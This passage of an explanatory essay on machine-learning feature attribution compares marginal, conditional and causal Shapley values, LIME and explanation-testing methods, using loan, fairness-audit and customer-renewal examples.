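| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
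| Only the second | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of the first** | **0.5** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Share of the second** | **0** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0** |

The columns differ only in the row where we know just the second feature. The marginal method draws the first feature from the whole population, where half of its values are 1, so the average prediction stays at 0.5. The conditional method draws it only from cases where the second feature is 1. The first feature is always 1 in those cases, so the average prediction is 1.

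The two features can be learned in two orders, each with a weight of ½. Under the marginal method, learning the second feature doesn't change the prediction in either order, so its share is ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. The first feature raises the prediction by 0.5 in both orders, so its share is the whole 0.5.

Under the conditional method, whichever feature is added first raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1, and the other does not change it. The second feature's share is ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25, and the first feature gets the same. The model does not use the second feature, but that feature gets half the credit because it reveals the value of the first.

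The causal shares depend on which feature, if either, causes the other. If the second feature, which the model ignores, causes the first, then setting the second to 1 also makes the first 1, and each gets a share of 0.25. If the first causes the second, or the two are equal only because they have a common cause, setting the second to 1 does not affect the first, so the second gets nothing. All these causal structures could produce the same data, so we cannot determine from the data which shares to report.

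### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement dates from the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, in which Lundberg and Lee defined v with conditional averages. These are hard to estimate, so they assumed the features were independent and used marginal averages as an approximation. Other researchers then looked for better approximations of the conditional averages. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake because the marginal averages were already the right quantity.

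The argument relies on the difference between a person's real features and the inputs to the model. Changing one input doesn't change the others, so to measure its effect we should let the inputs we haven't fixed vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match the one we have. The only causal fact we need is that the inputs determine the output, so we can ignore how real features such as phones, prices and incomes affect one another.

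In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right method depends on the purpose. They call marginal shares "true to the model" because only features the model uses can get credit, and conditional shares "true to the data" because they reflect correlations among the features.

To illustrate the marginal method, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by their shares under each method, then set the features to their average values one at a time, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

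This result was to be expected because the model was a logistic regression, which adds up the effects of the features on the log-odds scale. A feature's marginal share is then βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient, xᵢ is the applicant's value and μᵢ is the average. That is exactly how much the log odds fall when we set the feature to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal shares describe the model, but it does not test whether the changes would help anyone repay a loan.

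Chen and colleagues support the conditional method with an example from biology. They took real measurements of gene activity in patients with leukemia and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the total activity of 40 of the 1,000 genes, plus random noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to select a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional shares identified more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal shares.

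Conditional shares did better because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had ignored, some of which were among the 40. Genes with no effect on the response can get credit in the same way. That may be acceptable in a list of candidates for laboratory tests, but it does not identify causes. There was also an easier solution. A different type of model, Elastic Net, spreads its weights over correlated genes, and its marginal shares recovered the true genes about as well. Fitting it took seconds, while the calculations for the conditional shares took six hours on a laptop. (Neither ranking is a safe guide to which variables a model can do without, since Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, find that dropping one with a low Shapley value can make predictions worse.)

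Conditional shares are also useful when the model cannot be run. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) estimate attributions from only a table of inputs and predictions. They point out that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. Because such a table therefore cannot identify one particular model's shares, they aim for attributions that are true to the data.

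The two-feature example shows why. A model that returns the second feature and ignores the first makes the same predictions as the original in every case that occurs, but the marginal shares switch from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5. The conditional shares are 0.25 for each feature in both models.

### Unrealistic inputs and unused features

The two models in that comparison disagree only when one feature is 1 and the other is 0, which never happens in real cases. Their marginal shares therefore differ only because the calculation includes those inputs.

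Marginal methods routinely create unrealistic inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data in which the software may keep "never married" from one person's record and fill in "husband" from another's. The model will return a prediction for this combination, but nothing in its training data shows what the prediction should be. Janzing and colleagues can reply that the prediction is still a fact about the model, which is true, but that fact may not interest a user who cares only about real applicants.

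Conditional methods avoid evaluating the model on impossible people, but they give credit to features the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven also received shares of the credit. A feature can receive a share even if it was never an input to the model. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist size of people in a US health survey. When they added body mass index to the explanation without changing the model, it received conditional credit and the shares of the other features shrank. The conditional share of a feature therefore depends partly on which other features the analyst includes in the explanation.

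Conditional averages are also difficult to estimate. The obvious method is to find people in the data who match the applicant on the known features. But if her exact income, age and account balance each occur only once, she is the only match for any of them. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the whole difference from the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same share, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

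Analysts can treat people with similar values as matches, but then the shares depend on how similar the values have to be. Other methods assume that the data follow a particular statistical distribution or train a second model to generate the missing values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, published in 2023, describes this extra modelling as a disadvantage of the conditional approach. An error in the second model becomes an error in the explanation, even if the analyst can run the original model perfectly.

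### Adding a causal diagram

Heskes and colleagues argue that people usually want an explanation to take causes into account. They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. It predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012 and 6,241 for December 3. The temperature was about 13°C on both days, which is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal method nevertheless gave similar explanations for both predictions, attributing them mostly to temperature.

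The causal method treats the season as a cause of the weather. It assigned credit to both season and temperature, and its explanations for the two days differed. It can also separate a feature's direct effect, through its own entry in the model, from its indirect effect through other features. Marginal shares contain only direct effects, so they leave out the season's effect on the prediction through temperature.

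These shares still describe the prediction. They use causal relationships among the features, but the last step, from the features to the number of rentals, comes from the model. If the model has learned a spurious link between humidity and rentals, the causal shares will include it.

A lender would need assumptions about how income, employment, debt and phones affect one another, which are harder to make than the assumption that seasons affect temperatures. Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that a complete causal diagram is rarely available and that even a complete one may not be enough to calculate every effect. The practical version of their method needs only a rough causal ordering of groups of features, but the analyst must also decide whether features in the same group are correlated because they affect one another or because they have a common cause. In one of their examples, setting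 either obesity or sleep apnea changes the other if each contributes to the other, but not if a genetic predisposition causes both.

Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values include causes in a different way. They use conditional averages but count only some of the orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If the second feature causes the first in the two-feature example, we learn the second feature first, so it gets the whole 0.5 and the first gets nothing, even though the model uses only the first.

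People sometimes assign credit this way. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, imagine an online video and an identical, unauthorized copy. They think the creator of the original should get all the credit for the video's effects.

Asymmetric shares can be very sensitive to the assumed causal order. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. When it returns 1, the ordinary shares are 0.25 each. If the analyst places the first feature before the second in the causal order, the shares become 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no effect on the second. Frye and colleagues warn that users should have an expert verify any causal information, since wrong assumptions would cancel the method's benefits.

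### Auditing for a protected characteristic

These choices can decide the result of an audit. Suppose the first feature in the two-feature example is whether an applicant works part-time and the second is whether the applicant is a woman, and that all the women and none of the men work part-time. The model ignores sex and refuses everyone who works part-time. An auditor wants to explain why it refused one of the women.

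The marginal share for sex is 0, which correctly indicates that the model does not use it. The conditional share is 0.25. If we assume that sex affects working hours, the causal share is also 0.25, all of it an indirect effect. An asymmetric method that puts sex first gives it a share of 0.5. The auditor can therefore report 0, 0.25 or 0.5 for the same refusal without making an arithmetic error.

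Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional share could make an auditor wrongly believe that a model is sensitive to a feature it never uses. Chen and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because the share may reveal that a model depends on a protected characteristic through a proxy. They add that an auditor could also find proxies by checking which features correlate with the characteristic.

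A low share for sex does not rule out discrimination under either method. If a lender replaced sex with working hours in its model, the marginal share for sex would fall from 0.5 to 0, but the model would still refuse every woman and accept every man. The conditional share can be low even when the model uses sex directly. If sex is one of ten identical columns in the data, the conditional method divides the 0.5 equally among them, so sex gets 0.05.

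Attributions are an indirect way to answer either of the auditor's likely questions. To find out whether the model uses the sex entry, the auditor can change that entry on many forms and see whether any prediction changes. To find out whether the model refuses women more often than men, the auditor can count the refusals. In this example, changing the entry changes no prediction, and the model refuses all the women and none of the men.

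A harder question is whether gender affects decisions in ways the auditor considers unacceptable. Frye and colleagues designed a test for this and tried it on simulated college admissions. In one dataset, the college admitted 62% of the men and 38% of the women, but only because more women applied to a competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The test puts department choice before gender in every order, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once we know the department. Gender's share was zero for the model trained on the first dataset and nonzero for the model trained on the second.

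This is an advantage over ordinary Shapley values, which did not separate the two cases. But the test assumes that any influence of gender through the choice of department is acceptable. If the college had discouraged women from applying to the less competitive department, the same calculation could still give gender a share of zero.

With the causes in the usual order, the method can give very different results. Frye and colleagues also trained a model on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small share under the ordinary methods, but it had the largest share when they put age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status and occupation. A reader who saw only one of these results could misjudge what the model uses or how much sex reveals about its predictions.

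### What a reader needs to know

Researchers have not agreed on one value function. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026) describes the choice as controversial and compares an audit tool's results under the marginal and conditional methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 survey whose literature search ended in April 2025, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that authors should report them. It recommends marginal shares as the default for tabular data. It also recommends discussing conditional shares when features are structurally correlated, for example when one column is calculated from another.

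Naming the software is not enough. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, can calculate marginal shares or approximate conditional ones. The survey therefore proposes a checklist of ten things to report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training data and the exact output |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling of the results |
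| 3 | The baseline or reference data |
| 4 | The value function, or how the method changes the inputs |
| 5 | The path or the sets of features that the software used |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties the method has and lacks |
| 7 | The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty |
| 8 | Whether the attributions change when someone scrambles the model or its training labels |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability |
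| 10 | Known problems that could affect this use |

Items 8 and 9 are about how good an attribution is, which is a separate question from what it means. An attribution has a definite meaning only if the reader knows at least the model output, the baseline, the reference data and the treatment of missing features.

The output could be a probability, its log odds or the final decision. A share of 0.5 in log odds would raise a risk of 5% to about 8%, but a risk of 50% to about 62%.

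The shares divide up the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for the baseline, so they depend on which baseline we choose. Suppose a model flags only applicants who want a large loan and have a short credit history. If we compare a flagged applicant with someone who wants a small loan and has a long history, each feature gets half the credit. If we instead compare her with someone who wants an equally large loan but has a long history, her credit history gets all the credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* works through the equivalent calculation for a model that multiplies two features.

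When the baseline is an average, it depends on who is in the reference data. Suppose that, in the lender's model, an Android phone always adds three percentage points to the predicted risk, whatever the other entries are. If half the people in the reference data use Android, the phone's marginal share for the refused applicant is 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 points. If the lender compares her only with approved applicants, 20% of whom use Android, the share is 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4 points. If everyone in the reference data uses Android, the share is zero.

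Choosing how to treat missing features means choosing a value function. If the lender uses a causal value function, it should also publish the causal diagram or ordering, since a different diagram could give different shares for the same data.

The lender could put all four pieces of information in two sentences: "Your Android phone added 1.5 percentage points to your predicted risk of default, compared with the average prediction for all last year's applicants. We filled in missing entries at random from those applicants' forms, without matching them to your known entries." This describes the model precisely. Changing the phone entry to "iPhone" would lower the applicant's predicted risk by three points, but she could still misread the explanation and expect it to fall by 1.5.

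## Checking an explanation against the model it describes

The refused applicant might mistake the share that the explanation assigns to her phone for the effect of changing the phone entry. If so, the lender can enter "iPhone" on her form, run the model again, and show her within seconds how the output changes.

A dependence claim is true if the model behaves as the claim describes. To test one, we choose a specific change to the input, work out what the output should be if the claim is true, and compare that with the model's actual output on the changed input. The hard part is making the claim specific enough. For example, "Her phone raised her risk" doesn't specify which phone to compare hers with, or whether the price entry should change too.

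| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "With an iPhone entered, she would have got the loan." | Run the changed form | A prediction above the 10% cut-off |
| "Near her current income, each extra £1,000 lowers her risk by 0.2 points." | Run forms with slightly higher and lower incomes | A change of a different size or direction |
| "The model ignores sex." | Change the sex entry on many forms | Any change in a prediction |
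| "Her phone's share is 1.5 points." | Repeat the Shapley calculation with the same settings and reference data | A different share |

The claim that the model ignores sex is false if changing an applicant's sex alters even one prediction. Finding no change in a thousand predictions does not quite prove the claim, because the model might use sex only for a type of applicant missing from the sample. The claim about the phone's share is harder to check because it concerns an average over many partly blank forms, which no single rerun can confirm or refute.

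### Fitting a line to a curve

LIME's explanations are easier to test, because a linear formula predicts what the model will do nearby. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. To explain how a model classified a document, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It describes the document in terms that a person can follow, such as which words it contains, even if the model uses something more complicated.
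2. It makes many altered copies by deleting words at random, and runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a setting called the kernel width. Distant copies count for less.
4. It picks a small number of words and finds the linear formula for them that has the smallest weighted squared error, compared with the model's outputs.

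LIME's explanation consists of the coefficients of its formula. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The model classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who doubts the explanation can delete these words from some posts and run the model again.

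LIME can mislead when the model's predictions follow a curve. Suppose a lender's model uses only the size of the loan. For one applicant, the model predicts a risk of 12 − 3x + x³ percent, where x is how many thousands of pounds she adds to her request.

| Change in the loan | −£2,000 | −£1,000 | None | +£1,000 | +£2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 10% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 14% |

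If we fit a line to these five points with LIME's weights, its slope depends on the kernel width:

| Kernel width | Change in risk per extra £1,000 | Share of the variation that the line captures |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | −1.5 points | 64% |
| £2,000 | −0.04 points | Under 1% |
| £4,000 | +0.3 points | 5% |

Asking for more money seems to help her, make no difference or hurt her, depending on a setting she will probably never see. At a distance of £2,000, even the best of these lines predicts a risk of 9% when the model returns 14%.

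Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. In this example, the lender would see from the last column of the table that two of the three lines should not be used.

The random copies are another source of error, since two runs of LIME on the same case can use different copies and return different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because it weights the copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty from sampling. A lender can check how much the coefficients vary for its own model by running LIME several times on the same form.

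### A question that SHAP cannot reliably answer

People often use SHAP to estimate how a model's prediction would change if a feature were a little higher or lower. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many models this use of SHAP is no more reliable than guessing.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline case to the actual one.

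You can't tell from a feature's share how the prediction would respond to a small change in that feature. Suppose a model uses only income, and it predicts a 12% risk for an applicant when the average prediction is 6%. The shares must add up to the 6-point difference, so income gets all 6 points. This is true whether a small raise would increase or decrease her predicted risk. If her prediction equalled the average, income's share would be zero, even if another £1,000 would change the prediction a great deal.

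The proof extends this to models with many features. For any behavior near the applicant's form, such as a risk that rises with income, and any share for income, one can change the model's predictions for people whose incomes are far from hers until income has that share. These changes affect the baseline but not the model's behavior near her form. Income can therefore have the same share in two models, even though the risk near her form rises with income in one and falls in the other.

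Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test in which a user sees only the attribution and must decide whether the risk is rising or falling. Let p be the lowest probability, over all models where the risk is rising, that the user says "rising", and let q be the lowest probability, over all models where it is falling, that the user says "falling". By the theorem, p + q is at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves with p and q both equal to ½. If a user is guaranteed to recognize at least 90% of rising cases whatever the model, the guarantee for falling cases can be no higher than 10%.

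The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some of the baseline data further away. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Linear models are not that flexible, and attributions describe them correctly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the lender's phone entry if we know that Android always adds the same amount. We can then divide the share of 1.5 points by 50%, the proportion of people in the reference data who don't use Android, to recover the full effect of 3 points.

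Since p and q are worst cases, SHAP could still do well on the networks that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then took 20 cases, moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and compared the model's actual behavior with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient, which is the model's slope at that case, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.

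These mistakes can have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used Shapley values to judge which eligibility rules mattered in cancer trials. The study concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on a trial's estimate of how a treatment changed survival, but a value close to zero does not generally support that conclusion.

Running the model on nearby inputs avoids the problem because it measures the local behavior directly. For very small changes, the gradient is enough. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a guarantee requires when there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. Their example is a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. If changing those pixels by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 random runs have a more than 90% chance of detecting it, with no false positives. The number of runs required grows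 exponentially with the number of features that change together, so a lender asking about one entry on one form needs far fewer.

### When methods disagree

Many users compare several explanation methods instead of testing one. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted toward the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

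Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they listed the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. In most pairs of lists, fewer than a tenth of the words held the same position in both. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked larger patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also showed users conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

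Two methods can disagree and both describe the model correctly, because they answer different questions. Suppose a model's output is 3a + b, and for one case a is 1 and b is 10. The gradient ranks a first, because raising a by one unit adds 3 to the output, while raising b by one unit adds only 1. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero for both features, ranks b first, because b contributes 10 of the output's 13 points and a contributes 3. A user who knows which question they want answered does not need to favor one method over the other, and can often answer it by running the model instead.

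Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they describe the model correctly. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. Methods that work so similarly tend to make the same mistakes.

A single method can also give different results when someone retrains the model. *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of only 0.52 between attributions for networks that read electrocardiograms, all of which performed well and were trained identically except for their random starting points. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. If one accurate model relies more on the first of two nearly identical features and another relies more on the second, a ranking that is faithful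 to each model must differ between them. A ranking that stays the same must either rank the two features equally or be wrong about one of the models.

### Tests with random models and known answers

An early and influential way to test an explanation method is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and the second retrains the network on images with shuffled labels. A map that describes what the network learned should look very different after either change. A method that merely traced the outlines of objects would fail, because the outlines in an image stay the same whatever the network has learned.

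*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that some popular methods failed the test, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. It used images containing both a shape and a digit, with one network trained to recognize the shape and another the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Passing either version is limited evidence, because a map can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

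A stricter test compares explanations with a known correct answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds such a test from computer-generated birds with separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The wings' importance to a prediction is the model's original output minus its output when it is run again with the wings removed. Removing a part from an ordinary photograph would leave an image unlike anything in the training data, but this is much less of a problem here because the original bird dataset includes birds with missing parts.

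One dataset consisted of black silhouettes of the birds, and another contained time series made from the outlines. For tabular data, a network was trained on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correct importance of a feature was the change in the output when its value went down by one step. The table gives the average overlap between each method's attributions and the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means the method wasn't tested on that type of data.

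| Method | Tabular data | Silhouettes | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | – |
| LORE (based on decision rules) | 0.78 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | – |
| DeepLIFT (compares a network's activity with a baseline) | 0.64 | 0.38 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | – | 0.34 | 0.52 |
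| T-SHAP (SHAP for stretches of time), better version | – | – | 0.42 |

No method did well on all its test data, and the scores for silhouettes varied greatly between images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task.

The gradient's near-perfect score on tabular data is unsurprising, because the correct answer in that test is the effect of a tiny change in one feature, which is almost the definition of a gradient. SHAP, as configured in this test, measures a feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero, so it would score below 1 even if calculated without error. The tabular test is therefore good evidence about which method to use for questions about small changes, but not about which is best overall.

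Some researchers judge an explanation by whether the features it credits are associated with the outcome, rather than by whether the model uses them. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes SHAP, LIME and many other methods for crediting "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. For example, a model might estimate people's body weight from their weight when dressed and the weight of their clothes. If heavier people don't wear heavier clothes, the weight of the clothes is not associated with body weight. But the best model subtracts it from the dressed weight, so changing it changes the prediction. An attribution that credits the clothes is therefore correct about the model. It misleads only readers who take it to show which features are associated with body weight.

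### Whether a simplified explanation must be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". If a simple explanation matched the model on every input, it could replace the model. People keep the complicated model because no simple formula matches it, so any simple explanation must differ from it on some inputs. Rudin concluded that we should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand directly.

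This argument works against explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as a short list of rules meant to reproduce a lender's decisions. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time. Rules like that would give a different decision from the model's for roughly 15 in every 100 applicants, and those applicants would not know who they were. But the argument does not apply to every explanation. The statement "With an iPhone entered, the model returns 9%" is true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

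LIME is somewhere in between, since its formula is only supposed to hold near one case and may be slightly wrong even there. Some philosophers defend such explanations by comparing them with idealizations in science, which are deliberate distortions that aid understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the interactions between gas particles, which hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature when the pressure is low and the temperature is high. Sullivan describes an argument by the philosopher Will Fleisher that feature attributions work in a similar way, by simplifying the model, identifying which features make a difference to a prediction, and ignoring other patterns.

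Sullivan agrees that a false assumption, or idealization, can be useful, but on the theory she applies, it may distort only things that make no difference to what we want to explain. Physicists can check this for the ideal gas law by adding terms for the interactions between molecules and seeing that the terms are negligible. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution did not meet this condition. To save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km but that nitrogen from farms traveled much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Sullivan finds that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail as idealizations too.

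The loan example supports this cautious view. The line with a slope of −1.5 ignores the bend in the curve. For an applicant who might borrow £1,000 more, the error is tolerable, because the line predicts a risk of 10.5% and the model returns 10%. For someone who might borrow £2,000 more, the bend changes the answer. The comparison with the gas law therefore shows that the lender should check whether the simplification changes the answer for the people who will rely on it, but it does not show that a given explanation is good enough.

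### Stating a target and an error rate

Some philosophers of science want explanation tools to be documented like medical tests, which come with a statement of what they detect and how often they are wrong. The developer should state whether an explanation is about the model or about the world, and report how often the tool's explanations are false. LIME and SHAP do not normally come with error rates.

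A lender can estimate the error rate of a tool that explains its model. Suppose the tool states, for each of 1,000 past applicants, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk. An employee reruns the model on all 1,000 applications with income slightly increased and finds that the tool was wrong about 80 of them, an error rate of 8%.

Whether that is a good result depends on how hard the test was. If a higher income lowers the risk on 950 of the forms, someone who always answered "lower" without looking at the model would be wrong about only 50. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a false claim, and this one is not very severe. A better test would count errors separately for the 50 unusual forms and for applicants close to the cut-off, whose decisions are most likely to change. Someone other than the supplier should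 run it, since a supplier can make a model's explanations misleading.

The same kind of test works for the reasons a language model gives for its answers. Suppose a lender uses a language model to recommend a decision on each loan application and explain why. The explanation is also generated text, so it may omit something that affected the recommendation. An employee can change "Android" to "iPhone" in an application, leave everything else the same, and run both versions several times, because the answers may vary by chance. If the model usually recommends refusing the Android user and approving the iPhone user, but its explanations mention only income, they omit the phone's effect on the recommendation.

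## Deciding whether a dependence can be read as a cause

Checking whether an explanation matches the world is much harder than checking whether it matches the model, because nobody knows the features' true effects for real customers or borrowers. In a simulation, these effects are known because the programmer chooses them.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues run a simulation of this kind in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation. They generate 10,000 customers for an invented company that wants them to renew their subscriptions, train a model to predict who will renew, and compare the model's SHAP values with the true effects on renewal.

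### A company that wants more renewals

The company records eight features: the discount it offered, its ad spending on the customer, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, other interactions, and the state of the regional economy. It does not record how much a customer needs the product or how many bugs the customer runs into. The simulation uses all of these except the number of bugs reported to calculate the log odds of renewal:

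log odds = 1.26 × product need + 0.56 × usage + 0.7 × economy + 0.35 × discount + 0.105 × interactions + 0.035 × sales calls − 0.0175 × bugs faced + 0 × ad spending + a boost for a recent upgrade + noise − 2.8

The table compares the trained model with these equations for five of the features.

| Feature | What the model learned | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive, and about the same size |
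| Bugs reported | Positive | None |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive |
| Ad spending | Positive | None |
| Sales calls | Positive, but too small | Positive |

The model captures the economy's effect correctly because the simulation draws each customer's economy at random, independently of everything else. Customers in strong and weak economies are therefore otherwise alike on average, as they would be in an experiment.

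Heavy users run into more bugs, and customers who need the product are more likely to report them. Both groups tend to renew, so bug reports predict renewal, even though reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and running into one makes it slightly less likely. The finance department can use bug reports to forecast revenue, but adding bugs would not increase renewals.

The model's dependence on the discount is misleading for a similar reason. Sales staff offer bigger discounts to customers who seem uninterested. In the simulation, where product need has a standard deviation of about 1, a customer with a need of −1 gets an average discount of 31%, while one with a need of +1 gets 19%. The extra 12 percentage points raise the log odds of keeping the customer by 0.04, but the lower need reduces them by 2.5. Need isn't one of the model's inputs, so the model associates big discounts with lost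 customers.

For ad spending, the company has recorded all the data the model needs. It advertises more to active customers and to those who have just upgraded, and both groups are more likely to renew with or without ads. A model could predict renewal from usage and upgrades and ignore the ads. But training methods like this one favor simple models, and ad spending summarizes the other two features, so the model relies on it instead. This is the most dangerous of the model's four mistakes because it looks reasonable. Dillon and colleagues point out that the company might discover it only after raising its ad budget.

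Each sales call raises the log odds by 0.035 directly, by 0.105 through leading to another interaction, and by about 0.13 through increasing the customer's need for the product. Because interactions are also in the model, SHAP attributes much of this effect to them. When Dillon and colleagues train a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values are closer to the true effect. Training on a single feature works here because the simulation assigns sales calls at random, but it would still give the wrong effect for discounts.

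### Five steps before acting

The simulation suggests a procedure for deciding whether to read a dependence as a cause. The table applies it to three of the features.

| Step | Ad spending | Discount | Sales calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the intervention | Spend more on ads for a customer | Offer 30% instead of 10% at renewal | Make one more call |
| 2. Draw the assumed causes | Usage and upgrades affect both ads and renewal | Product need affects both discount and renewal | Calls affect interactions, need and renewal |
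| 3. List the confounders | Usage and upgrades, both measured | Product need, unmeasured | None |
| 4. List the intermediate steps | None | None | Interactions and product need |
| 5. Choose a method | Adjust for the confounders | Run an experiment or find another source of randomness | Compare customers by number of calls, without adjusting for interactions |

The first step matters because one feature can correspond to several actions. "More bugs reported" could mean encouraging customers to report bugs, which has no effect here, or shipping a buggier product, which loses customers.

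The second step needs knowledge from outside the data. Dillon and colleagues know the causal diagram because they wrote the simulation, but a real company would have to ask its staff. The SHAP plot can help by showing what to ask about. In Dillon and colleagues' story, analysts see the strange result for discounts, suspect a programming error, and then learn from coworkers how the sales team decides whom to offer a discount.

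People often confuse the third and fourth steps because confounders and mediators look the same in the data, and only the direction of causation distinguishes them. Ad spending is strongly correlated with usage, and sales calls are strongly correlated with interactions. We should adjust for usage because it affects ad spending, but not for interactions, because they result from sales calls and adjusting for them would remove part of the effect we want to measure.

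### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

A partial dependence plot shows a model's average prediction at each value of one feature. To draw one for discounts, an analyst enters a 10% discount for all 10,000 customers, leaves their other features unchanged, runs the model and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same for 20%, 30% and so on. If g is the model, x is the chosen discount and cᵢ is customer i's other features, the height of the curve at x is:

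PD(x) = (1/n) Σ g(x, cᵢ)

This is the same average that marginal Shapley values use when only one feature is known. If the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a plot of a feature's marginal SHAP values has the same shape as its partial dependence plot.

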